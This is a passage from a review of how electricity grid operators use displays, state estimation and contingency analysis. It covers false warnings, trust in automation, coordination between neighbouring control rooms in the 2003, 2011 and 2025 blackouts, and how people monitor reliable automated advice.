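In *Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent*, Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson (2017) applied the method to a display for monitoring a wide area of the grid. They interviewed people, held focus groups and observed operations, then analysed the goals and constraints of running a grid to decide what the display should contain. The design scored above the benchmark on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire.

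That is encouraging, but the questionnaire measures how usable people find a design, not whether they notice trouble sooner or choose better actions. In the Halden alarm study, operators' usability ratings did not match their performance.

### Displays built on synchronised measurements

Phasor measurement units give wide-area displays a newer source of data. They measure voltages many times a second and stamp each reading with satellite time, so that software can compare readings from distant substations. They also measure the phase angle, the position of the alternating voltage in its cycle. For two points joined by a line, the power flow *P* is approximately

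P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and δ is the difference in phase angle.

Suppose two identical lines join two regions, and the voltage angle between the regions is 20 degrees. If one line trips and the other has to carry the same total power, the sine of that angle must double from 0.34 to 0.68, so the angle widens to about 43 degrees. An operator who saw the angle jump would know that the connection between the regions had weakened, even without seeing which line had tripped.

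Operators have at least seen such displays and commented on them, at a workshop where the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) compared how several vendors' software presented specific grid events. NASPI promoted the technology partly for its speed, since operators could see events within fractions of a second instead of every four seconds. Fresher data is valuable, but an operator who needs a minute to interpret a display gains little from getting the data three seconds earlier. The workshop collected opinions and didn't measure performance.

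*Improving Operator Situation Awareness by Phasor Measurement Unit (PMU) Data Visualization* (Rantanen, Fokoué and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest, sets out design criteria for showing PMU data to dispatchers and describes a prototype that meets all of them. A SAGAT test could check whether the prototype also improves situation awareness, which meeting the criteria does not guarantee.

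### From students to certified operators

The Illinois experiments are good evidence about visual search. The researchers assigned students to displays largely at random, so the displays are the most likely cause of the differences between groups. A patch of dark red probably draws an experienced operator's attention much as it does a student's, and it hides a capacitor symbol from both.

The experiments can't show how a display interacts with what operators already know. In their 2001 paper, Overbye and colleagues called the set-up "admittedly a far cry from a control center environment", where experienced people use familiar displays to run a familiar network. An operator with ten years on one system may know which capacitor supports which substation, so a table might slow them much less than it slowed the students, and a contour might help them less. Staff at a reliability coordinator,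 who watch a far larger network and know each part of it less well, could gain more from a contour.

The students also knew that trouble was coming, because in every trial of the 118-bus experiment a fault occurred 5 to 15 seconds after the start and a beep announced it. The researchers measured how quickly people located and fixed a problem after an alarm, not whether they noticed one developing during a quiet shift or foresaw what the next failure would do. Operators now need that foresight more than before. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a design project on managing congestion, describes more frequent overloads, narrower safety margins and growing demands for information as renewable generation increases.

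In the 118-bus experiment, every group took under seven seconds on average to find the worst voltage, so even the best display saved only a few seconds. That is little compared with the many minutes operators usually have to correct a low voltage, although a near-collapse like the one on Delmarva allows far less. The specialist whom Goodwin and colleagues observed had to search through ten windows to investigate one alarm. A display that brought that information together would probably save the specialist far more time than a faster way of spotting one low voltage.

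## Why do operators doubt contingency analysis and state estimator results?

Contingency analysis warns about overloads that no meter can show, because the failure that would cause them hasn't happened. This makes the warnings hard to check. For *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013) interviewed operating and engineering staff at 11 organisations in western North America, including grid operators, utilities and generating companies. They found that operators sometimes disregarded the state estimator and contingency analysis because they believed the results gave no useful guidance.

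Operators doubted the results partly because of known errors in the network model, especially in its treatment of remedial action schemes. These are automatic controls that take a preset action after a specified failure, such as shutting down a generator when a certain line trips. The model could also have the wrong connections because nobody had reported an outage or a switch had no position sensor. Live data from neighbouring grids was sometimes missing or hard to get. These complaints all concern the calculation's inputs. They come from interviews, so they show that distrust exists but not how often an operator dismissed a particular warning.

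### From a wrong breaker status to a false warning

Suppose, in an invented case, that line 3 between Seattle and Renton is back in service. Three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 units, are the only route between the two cities. Together they carry 150 units, or 50 each. If line 1 tripped, lines 2 and 3 would carry 75 each, within their limits.

Now a worn contact starts to report that one of line 3's breakers is open, although it is closed. SCADA passes the signal on, and the EMS removes line 3 from the network model. The estimator has to fit the readings to a network with only two lines. The meters on those lines each read 50, but the meters at Renton show 150 units arriving. If all three readings have equal weight, the estimator looks for the flow per line, *f*, that minimises

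2(*f* − 50)² + (2*f* − 150)²

The estimate is about 67 units, a compromise that matches none of the readings. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, removes line 1, moves its 67 units to line 2, and calculates that line 2 would reach 133% of its limit, when the true figure is 75%.

A real estimator has many more readings and discards those that fit worst. Discarding readings doesn't help here, because every reading is right and only the breaker status is wrong. If the software discards the total of 150, the prediction for line 2 becomes 100%. If it discards the two line readings, the prediction becomes 150%. The operator gets a false warning either way, and the warning will recur on every run until somebody corrects the breaker status.

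The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose line 3 is out of service, but the contact shows it as in service. Lines 1 and 2 carry 75 units each, and the meter on line 3 reads zero. The estimator fits these readings and the total to three lines and arrives at 50 units per line.

| Line 3 in reality | Line 3 in the model | Estimated flow per line | Predicted load on line 2 if line 1 trips | True load |
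|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service | Out | 67 | 133% | 75% |
| Out | In service | 50 | 75% | 150% |

In the second case, the contingency list is empty even though the grid is one failure away from a severe overload. The meter on line 3 reveals both errors, since power can't flow through an open breaker, and a closed line should carry some power when the connection is loaded.

### Stale data, old models and known plans

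Sometimes the readings are faulty. Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company that triggered a software fault when it loaded a new network model. The estimator kept solving with power measurements that had stopped updating, so operators received new solutions computed from old data. The company later added alerts for analogue measurements that don't update for 15 minutes and digital signals that don't update for an hour. This helps, but with a run every five minutes, a frozen power reading could still affect three runs before the alert appears.

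Errors in the model can last much longer. An engineer may forget to enter a line's new rating, or two departments may keep different models of the same network. EPRI Journal's *A New Approach to Eliminate Conflicting Data and Support Accurate Grid Analyses* describes engineers "data-chasing" when two analysis tools give different results. They have to find out whether the cause is a wrong model, a wrong assumption about grid conditions, or a difference between the tools' algorithms. An ERCOT engineer warns in the article that staff may otherwise spend time and money on a problem that doesn't exist.

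A warning can also be arithmetically correct and still need no action. If a remedial action scheme responds to the loss of line 1 by shutting down a generator that feeds the other lines, the overload on line 2 will soon clear. Contingency analysis will still report the overload if its definition of that contingency leaves out the scheme. Including the scheme doesn't always solve the problem. Anderson and colleagues explain that some schemes operate only when voltage or frequency stays beyond a threshold for a set time. Because contingency analysis calculates only the settled state after a failure, it can miss a temporary dip that would set off the scheme. Transient stability analysis, which simulates the moments after a failure, can show whether the scheme would operate, but it is complex, needs more detailed models, and is much less common in control rooms.

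Operators may also have an approved plan for an overload, such as switching another line after the trip. The overload still appears on the list, which gives them another reason to skim the list.

### A tool that fails and a tool that nobody believes

Bad data from outside a company's area can stop the estimator. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company with two groups of servers that exchanged data with other control centres. The backup group's database had become corrupted and its index had shifted, so statuses and values no longer matched their devices. When the estimator switched to the backup data, hundreds of devices outside the company's area appeared to change position. This split the modelled network into isolated areas, and the estimator failed to converge, meaning its repeated corrections never settled on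 a solution.

Staff blocked updates from certain outside companies and manually marked those companies' devices as closed. Rebooting the backup servers corrected the database, but nobody established what had corrupted it. In the meantime, the company asked its reliability coordinator to monitor contingencies and used a simpler backup calculation based on line outage distribution factors, each of which is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. In the earlier training example, lines 1 and 2 have equal limits and are each loaded to 70%. The predicted load on line 2 after losing line 1 is 134.8%, so the factor is (134.8 − 70) / 70, or about 0.93.

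In this case, the operators had no result to reject because none was available. Results were also unavailable in the incident described in NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015), where an estimator failed to solve for 37 minutes. The company never found the cause because it had not been saving cases for later analysis. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes another failure, in which faulty antivirus software froze a company's EMS servers.

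NERC counted 103 losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis between 2018 and 2020, but this measures how often the tools were unavailable, not whether operators doubted their results. Frequent failures probably encourage operators to manage without a tool, but reports on single incidents aren't enough to test that.

### What the industry reviews led to

After the 2003 blackout, NERC set up a task force on real-time tools. The *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008) followed three years of fact-finding and a survey of the industry's practices that NERC called the most comprehensive ever. The task force wanted to make five tools mandatory: alarm tools, telemetry systems, the software that works out how equipment is connected, the state estimator and contingency analysis.

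The group that took up the recommendations observed that many smaller companies lacked the staff or expertise to keep models up to date, according to NERC's *RTBPSSG Meeting Notes* (2009). Its members also asked why a larger company should suffer because a smaller one didn't have the right tools. The group decided to specify functions and leave the choice of tools open.

NERC (2016) eventually took a similar approach, asking FERC to approve two standards. These require companies to have criteria for the quality of their data and analysis, indicate that quality, and act on problems. Companies must also notify operators when alarm software fails. The standards do not require any company to own a state estimator.

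Companies must show operators the quality of the data, but NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) says they do not have to show operators the quality of the *analysis*, because support engineers sometimes monitor it instead. An operator could therefore see healthy readings and a normal-looking contingency list with no sign that the estimator's solution was poor. If the engineer who gets the warning is asleep at home, the operator may keep using the list for some time.

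The 2021 joint review by FERC, NERC and the regional bodies was fairly reassuring. FERC reported that operators were prepared for limited failures because they had redundant systems and data sources. For rare failures of the main tools lasting more than two hours, companies needed to develop alternative data sources and analyses. Calhoun and Thiry's slides about the review, *Real-time Assessments* (2021), suggest setting a criterion for starting the backup plan, such as 10 or 15 minutes. That works well when a tool has visibly stopped, but a tool that keeps producing wrong answers won't trigger the plan. The slides' other advice, to give operators ways to measure how inaccurate data affects the results, therefore matters more for trust.

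### How operators and engineers judge a tool

Alexandra von Meier's 1999 paper, *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation*, traces the disagreement between operators and engineers over new technology in electric utilities to the different ways they picture the system. Each group's picture suits its job. Engineers work with abstract models and precise calculations, while operators think of the grid as physical equipment that can behave unexpectedly.

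Anderson and colleagues build on her work by comparing engineers and operators. Engineers model two transformers with the same rating as identical, but to operators each has its own sound, vibration and temperature. Engineers tend to appreciate a new algorithm for its novelty and performance, while operators expect a tool to be extremely consistent, available, reliable and accurate before they use it.

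Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that few citable sources describe how operators use their tools, but the comparison helps explain how a tool can pass engineers' tests and still not satisfy operators. A new estimator that is slightly more accurate on average but fails during storms may look better in a study, but the operator on shift during a storm will, with good reason, consider it worse than the old one.

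### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, relying on a tool where it performs badly, and too little leads to disuse, neglecting a tool that would have helped. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced both terms in this sense in 1997.

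Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. An operator might trust contingency analysis for the company's own high-voltage lines but not for a part of the network where neighbours send poor data, or might trust it in general but not in the hour after a model update. Such specific trust is better than a single overall opinion of the tool. In the Seattle–Renton case, the sensible response is to doubt results that depend on line 3 until somebody fixes the contact, and to keep using the rest.

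Trusting a warning is also different from trusting the absence of one. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer uses *compliance* for acting on a warning and *reliance* for assuming that all is well when there is none. An operator who dismisses false overload warnings all night may still take an empty list as proof that the grid is secure.

NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) shows how risky that assumption can be. While running a study, a support engineer unknowingly changed settings in the live system and disabled half of its contingency lists. The estimator's solution still had a valid time stamp, and the EMS had no alarm for disabled lists. The company discovered the problem only when its reliability coordinator called about a particular contingency. The operators had seen no false warnings that might have made them suspicious, and being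 more sceptical of warnings would not have helped them.

### How often is a warning right?

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false warnings if real problems are rare. Let *b* be the share of cases that are real problems, *h* the share of real problems that the tool catches, and *w* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The chance that a warning is right is

P(real | warning) = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

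As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a real problem, and the tool catches 95% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 real problems and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of its 2,093 warnings, or about 4.5%, would be right.

The tool is much more trustworthy when it gives no warning. Of the 97,907 cases without a warning, only five are real problems, or about one in 20,000. So an operator can be right to doubt almost every warning and to be reassured when there is none, as long as the tool is working normally, which it was not in the 2018 incident.

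| Situation | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.5% |
| Tool catches every real problem | 4.8% |
| Tool wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases | 49% |
| Storm: 1 case in 20 is real | 71% |
| Storm, and tool wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases | 33% |

Reducing false warnings makes the remaining ones much more believable, but catching every real problem has little effect on believability. Utilities that want operators to believe contingency analysis should therefore fund telemetry and model maintenance before looking for a more sophisticated algorithm.

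As the storm rows show, an operator who has learned over months of quiet shifts that warnings are nearly always false will be badly wrong in a storm, when most of them may be real. In the last row, the tool is also less accurate, as it might be when data links fail and the network is in an unusual configuration. Even then, a warning is about seven times as likely to be right as on a quiet day.

The formula also treats the cases as independent, but one wrong breaker status can cause dozens of false warnings, which all disappear when somebody corrects it. An operator who knows about the faulty contact can discount those warnings and take the others more seriously than the overall 4.5% would justify.

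Doubt is rational if it leads to a check. At two minutes each, checking all 2,093 warnings would take about 70 hours, or 44 minutes for each real problem found. That is a lot of work, but a missed overload can leave customers without power. Ignoring the warnings is reasonable only when the operator already knows what fault is making them false, the fault is still present, and the warnings concern the part of the network it affects.

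### Experiments on false alarms

The best-known experiments on false alarms tested students. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other students tended to answer all the alarms or none.

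Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. A person who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss three quarters of the real problems and still waste time on false ones. If transmission operators used matching with the invented tool, they would respond to about one warning in 22.

False alarms may also make operators less willing to trust that no alarm means no problem. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and gauges to monitor with an automated aid. An aid that gave many false alarms harmed overall performance more than one that missed many problems. The false alarms reduced both compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (trusting the aid when it was silent), whereas the misses seemed to reduce only reliance. A contingency tool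 with many false warnings could therefore push operators back to scanning raw measurements, which takes attention away from other tasks.

Professionals don't always behave like the students. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres. About 45% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true warnings or responded late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

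The controllers could see the traffic for themselves, so they didn't have to judge a warning by its track record alone. Transmission operators can check a warning themselves only when the problem is simple, such as the loss of one of two parallel lines. False warnings probably do the most damage in more complicated cases, though nobody appears to have tested this with transmission operators.

### Checking a suspect result

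An operator who doubts the 133% warning can first check how well the tools are working. NERC's 2019 guidance lists useful signs, including the time since the last solution, how many repeated corrections the estimator needed, how many contingencies it couldn't solve, and unusual voltages. Another is bus mismatch, the difference between the power flowing into a bus and the power flowing out. A solution in which these don't balance is a poor starting point for contingency analysis.

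The next step is to compare the estimate with the meters. In the Seattle–Renton case, the estimator gives 67 units for line 2, while the meters at both ends read 50. The meter on line 3 also reads 50, although the display shows the line out of service. The operator can call the substation or send a crew to confirm the breaker's position, then correct the status by hand and rerun the analysis. If the warning disappears and the estimate moves to 50, the breaker status was almost certainly the cause.

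The operator can also ask the reliability coordinator whether its own analysis shows the overload. A different answer is informative, as the 2018 incident showed, and NERC advises companies to investigate such differences. Agreement does not prove that the result is correct, because the coordinator may receive the breaker status over a data link from the same faulty contact, and both analyses would then contain the same error.

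Persistent errors need an engineer to investigate them. Chen, Sarma and colleagues (2010) describe how ERCOT's operations engineers use several monitoring tools and the estimator's own results to find wrong connections and wrong equipment data in the network model.

Fixing a fault doesn't immediately restore operators' trust. In an experiment with a simulated juice-pasteurising plant, published by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992, people's trust in the system fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. An explanation can speed this up. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reported that people who knew why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. Telling operators that a worn contact caused the false warnings is therefore useful, but they also need evidence that the results are now right.

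To get that evidence, Whitely and colleagues recommend that the company check after each actual contingency whether the analysis had identified it and how accurate the prediction was. Major failures are too rare to build up a record quickly, but planned maintenance could add to it. Each time a crew takes a line out, the company can compare the flows that contingency analysis predicted for the loss of that line with the metered flows.

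## How do neighbouring control rooms share one picture of the grid?

An operator who asks the reliability coordinator about a suspect warning learns something only if the coordinator has better data or a better model. Neighbouring control rooms likewise depend on each other for data and models. When a line trips, its power moves to other paths, whoever owns them, but measurements, outage plans and network models stay inside each company unless someone arranges to share them.

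### One outage, three kinds of awareness

In 1997 Endsley and W. M. Jones distinguished two kinds of awareness in groups. Team situation awareness is how well each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared situation awareness is how far members have the same facts where their jobs overlap. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues developed a third idea in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, where knowledge is spread across the whole system of people, displays and documents, and the links between them.

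An invented outage shows how the three differ. Two companies, North and South, share a border. South has a substation there with two transformers, each carrying 160 megawatts against a limit of 400. North has a line nearby that carries 300 megawatts. If the line trips, 40% of its flow, or 120 megawatts, will shift to South's substation. Each transformer would then carry 220 megawatts, which is safely within its limit.

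South now takes one transformer out for maintenance. The other carries 320 megawatts, 80% of its limit. If North's line trips, that transformer will carry 440 megawatts, or 110% of its limit. Neither company can see the danger in its own measurements.

North and South have shared awareness if both operators know that the transformer is out, that losing North's line would overload the other one, and who will act. North's operator doesn't need to know which switches South's crew has locked.

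Whether operators in neighbouring control rooms have team awareness depends on how their companies define their jobs. If each operator's job is to look after only their own company's equipment, both can know everything their jobs require while the grid is one failure away from an overload. NERC's standard on transmission operations helps prevent this by requiring a transmission operator to inform "known impacted" neighbours of operations that could cause an emergency. But a company whose network model stops at its border may not know which neighbours its operations affect.

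All the facts exist somewhere in the wider system. South's schedule lists the outage, North's SCADA shows the 300 megawatts, and the coordinator's model contains the 40%. The distributed view helps trace where each fact is and how it could reach someone. But it is too generous to count facts that nobody has put together as awareness, since a display isn't aware of anything. The practical test is whether the 110% figure reaches someone who can act on it before the line trips.

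### Switching work on the British network

The main field study of distributed awareness on a power grid comes from Britain. *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, reports the results, and Salmon's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008), gives the details. Most engineers would call the setting transmission, because the company ran 400 and 275 kilovolt lines and 341 substations across England and Wales, but the thesis calls it "energy distribution".

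Eleven of the company's staff took part, in two planned jobs. In one, four people switched out three transformer circuits at a substation in East London. In the other, seven people made equipment safe for maintenance at a rural substation and along a line to another substation. A control-room operator directed each job by telephone while looking after other parts of the grid.

Two observers sat in the control room and one went into the field. They recorded what people did and said, and later interviewed the control-room operator and senior field staff about their main decisions. Salmon used this material to draw propositional networks, diagrams that link the pieces of information in use, such as "switching instructions", "isolation" and "time", and marked who used each piece. An expert from the company reviewed the results.

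In the London job, the two field workers each used 77 pieces of information, the control-room operator used 53, and an operator at a separate command centre used 44. The rural job was similar, with 91 and 84 for two of the field workers and 67 for the control room. The control-room operator knew who was doing what, why, and what came next, but not the detailed steps. Salmon concluded that the participants' awareness was compatible rather than shared, because each person had a different picture and the pictures fitted together. The control room's picture was sometimes out of date because field staff had gone out of telephone range, though this did no harm on either job.

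The numbers are only a rough guide. For two participants in the rural job, the total is larger than the sum of their counts for the separate phases, which can't be right. Unlike SAGAT, the study asked no questions with correct answers, so its evidence that everybody knew enough is that the work finished without incident.

Salmon's thesis also overstates how much its view differs from shared awareness. It describes shared awareness as giving everyone access to all the information, whereas Endsley and Jones ask for common knowledge only where jobs overlap. The British staff had plenty of this common knowledge. The control-room operator read out each instruction and the field worker read it back to make sure they both had the same information.

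Salmon suggests that designers might do better to give each person only the information their role requires. That seems sensible for planned switching inside one company, with one person in charge. It is riskier between neighbours in a disturbance, when operators can suddenly need information that nobody had assigned to their role. Another thesis, Sorensen's *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that better distributed awareness went with better task performance, and that more effective teams communicated a great deal and in a different pattern from less effective ones. The study did not involve grid operators, and a correlation does not show whether the communication made the teams effective.

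### What each link carries

Neighbouring companies exchange most of their live data over links between their control centres' computers, using a standard called the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP). The two companies agree on a list of measurements and breaker positions that each may read. Through ICCP, North would see that South's transformer breaker is open and that the reading is valid, but not whether the breaker tripped or a crew opened it, or when the transformer will be back. The neighbour receives nothing that isn't on the list, and when a new breaker is installed, both companies have to add it to their systems.

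A wide-area model turns such data into predictions. Reliability coordinators keep detailed models of their own areas and usually replace distant networks with a few artificial lines and generators that behave in roughly the same way. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the model can't show an overload inside those distant networks. In Europe, each transmission operator models its grid for the coming hours and day, and regional coordination centres merge these models into one. The merged model covers a very wide area, but it is based on what operators expect, so by the afternoon it may differ from the actual grid.

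Operators use telephone hotlines to share what the data leaves out, such as reasons, doubts and intentions. South's operator can say, "We could have the transformer back in 40 minutes if you need it." But a call takes time, usually reaches one person, and happens only if somebody realises that the neighbour needs to know.

North American coordinators also post written notices on NERC's Reliability Coordinator Information System. A notice reaches all the coordinators at once and leaves a record. But it contains only what the sender thought worth writing, and the receiving coordinator still has to pass it on to the transmission operator who needs it.

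Europe's shared awareness system, run by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives control rooms a view of the whole continent. The European Union's 2017 guideline on system operation requires operators to exchange certain data through such a tool, including frequency, cross-border flows, total generation, and whether each grid is in a normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration state. The required data do not include voltage, which operators send only to neighbours close enough to be affected. A control room in Poland can therefore see that Spain has declared an alert, but may have to ask the Spanish operator for the cause.

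### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The US-Canadian government task force on the 2003 blackout reconstructed who knew what that afternoon. The main parties were FirstEnergy in Ohio, its coordinator MISO, and its neighbour American Electric Power (AEP), whose coordinator was PJM.

| Time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails | Nobody on its control desk |
| 14:32 | AEP calls about a line the two companies share, which has tripped and reclosed | AEP; FirstEnergy has had no alarm |
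| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor MISO |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from the substation | AEP; FirstEnergy's operator still sees no problem |
| 15:36 | MISO calls FirstEnergy about what would happen if the Hanna–Juniper line tripped | MISO doesn't yet know that it tripped four minutes ago |

The shared line tripped for good at 15:41, and the uncontrolled cascade began at about 16:06.

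Salmon argues that some apparent failures of awareness are failures of communication, in which a person reasons correctly from what they have been told. This describes MISO well, because it didn't know that a line outside its area had tripped, so its state estimator couldn't solve, and it was monitoring important lines with data that wasn't live.

AEP twice gave FirstEnergy correct information by phone, but the operator set it aside because there had been no alarm. The operator didn't know that FirstEnergy's own alarms had stopped. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but didn't effectively tell the control desk. When two control rooms disagree about whether something happened, it is therefore worth asking how each would know.

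The task force also found that MISO and PJM had no effective procedure for responding when one saw a limit violation in the other's area near their boundary. Without one, more data would not have settled which of them should act.

### Arizona and Southern California, 8 September 2011

In the 2011 San Diego blackout, neighbouring control rooms mainly lacked a model of the wider grid. At 15:27 a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped, and its power spread through the networks of several companies. Less than a minute later, it overloaded two transformers belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the California desert, and both disconnected. San Diego was dark about 11 minutes after the line tripped, and about 2.7 million customers lost power in all.

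This event resembled the North–South case on a larger scale. The joint FERC and NERC inquiry, published in 2012, found that transmission operators in the area typically monitored only one bus outside their own systems, so they couldn't see how a neighbour's line trip would affect them, or how their own would affect a neighbour. The coordinator and several companies also paid too little attention to equipment below 100 kilovolts, including the 92-kilovolt network on the low side of those transformers.

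Before the event, Imperial's contingency analysis showed on screen that losing one of the transformers would overload the other, but the operator wasn't watching the results. On the distributed view of situation awareness, the system held that knowledge, but it didn't change the outcome.

Control rooms also failed to pass on some information and passed on some that was wrong. At least one company had been without working contingency analysis for more than 30 minutes and had told neither the coordinator nor its neighbours, who could have watched its area more closely. After the line tripped, its operator told the coordinator and another company that it would soon be back, so all three control rooms wrongly expected it to return soon. The voltage angle between the two ends of the line had become too wide to reclose it quickly, and the company had no tool to measure the angle.

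### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The control rooms coordinated before the Iberian blackout. Power and voltage began to oscillate around midday. One oscillation was mainly Iberian, and another, from 12:19 to 12:22, involved much of continental Europe. Modern Power Systems reports that control rooms reduced exports from Spain to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed how the direct-current link between the two countries operated. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, says that it and its French counterpart RTE continually revise their agreed procedure for such events. Red Eléctrica was a party to the blackout, so it had an interest in describing the procedure favourably.

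ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, confirms that the joint measures, which followed a procedure shared by the two control rooms, damped the oscillations. The measures also raised the voltage, because lines carrying less power behave more like capacitors, as the open line at Homer did in the training scenario. The voltage stayed within the operating range, but the increase contributed to the voltage problem.

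After that, events moved too fast for the control rooms to confer. The first large loss of generation in the final sequence came at 12:32:57, as equipment began to disconnect because of high voltage. Within 24 seconds, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Shunt reactors lower voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not switch in the rest by hand in time.

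Better awareness could have helped only beforehand, and the investigation found some gaps in that period. The upper voltage limit was 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal, so a reading of 425 near the border would be normal to the Spanish operator and a violation to the Portuguese one. A data link that shared the reading would not show this difference. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the panel recommends a common range of 380 to 420 kilovolts.

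Digital Substation also reports that all the coordination calculations that morning showed the grid could survive the loss of any single element. Even if every control room had that result, they could still have been unprepared for many generators disconnecting within seconds. Local distribution companies had no live data on solar installations below one megawatt. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some events happened in places "not fully observable from the TSO perspective" (TSO is the European term for a transmission operator).

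ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends closer coordination and data exchange among everyone involved in the power system. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* adds that the recommendations cover cross-border coordination and that the panel incorporated the regional coordination centres' own investigation. But none of the causes in ENTSO-E's briefing is a missed message or a misunderstanding between neighbouring control rooms. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports later criticism of Red Eléctrica's control over the power stations that restart the grid. The Iberian blackout is therefore weak evidence for better hotlines, and better evidence for common limits and for studying the side effects of joint procedures.

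### When only one side has the advice

No published study appears to have tested what happens when neighbouring control rooms have different ML advisories, so we have to infer the likely problems from these cases.

Suppose North has a tool that predicts line faults from weather and past trips. A wildfire is approaching North's line, and the tool puts the chance of a trip in the next hour at 30%. North's operator accepts its advice and moves generation to cut the flow on the line from 300 to 200 megawatts. Over the data link, South's operator sees only that the flow has fallen. He or she may take this for an ordinary change in the market and let the maintenance run late, even though the prediction would have been a good reason to call the crew back. If North's operator rejects the advice, South's operator gets no sign of the prediction.

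North could send South the prediction, the reason for it, how long it is valid, and what North's operator decided. Forwarding every advisory would give South a new source of nuisance alarms, so the companies would need a threshold, such as forwarding only advisories that change a contingency result in the neighbour's system. They would also need to tell each other when a tool is out of service. In 2011, neighbours were not told that contingency analysis had failed, which suggests that companies won't share this information without a rule.

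Two advisories can conflict because they are based on different data, limits or goals. If North's tool hasn't received the transformer outage, it will show no problem, while South's tool warns of 110%. The operators should compare the inputs before arguing about the advice, as FirstEnergy and AEP could have done with their alarms.

Even with the same data, the tools may propose different remedies. North could reduce the flow on its line to 200 megawatts, so that a trip would shift only 80 megawatts and leave South's transformer at its limit, provided the reduction didn't add to the transformer's load beforehand. Or South could take 40 megawatts off the transformer. If both operators act, customers pay for two remedies when one would do, and neither will act if each assumes the other will.

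When companies calculate different operating limits, NERC's rule is to use the more restrictive one. Conflicting advice is harder to settle this way because an action that is cautious about one risk can increase another. In Iberia, the action meant to limit oscillations raised the voltage. It is safer for the coordinator to run both proposed actions through one model, separately and together, and then decide who does what.

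Agreement between the tools' advisories would be reassuring only if the tools could fail separately. If each tool misses 10% of problems and the misses are independent, both will miss 1% of problems. If both take the transformer's status from the same faulty data link, or learned from the same past cases, they could both miss close to 10%.

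## How well do people monitor automated advice that is usually right?

When two tools share a faulty data link and give the same wrong advice, only an operator who checks the advice can stop the error. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1980s, usually by giving people an automated aid that works for a while and then fails. Most participants were students or pilots, so the results apply to transmission operators only by analogy.

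### Why people check less

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would expose the error, *L* is the loss from acting on bad advice, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's switching advice is wrong once in 200 times, a check catches four out of five errors, and an undetected error takes ten hours to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or 2.4 minutes, so it is just worth making if it takes two minutes. It may not be worth making in a storm, when the operator has more urgent uses for those two minutes.

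If an error could black out a town, *L* is far larger and the check is clearly worthwhile. But the operator incurs *c* with every check and rarely experiences *L*. At one error in 200, about 61% of operators would see no errors in their first 100 recommendations. Any of them who judged the tool by that record alone would put its error rate close to zero.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who rarely looks at a very reliable system may be dividing attention sensibly and still miss a failure. Complacency means checking a tool less than its real reliability warrants, so a missed failure alone does not prove it. Researchers must work out how much checking the task required before they can call an operator complacent.

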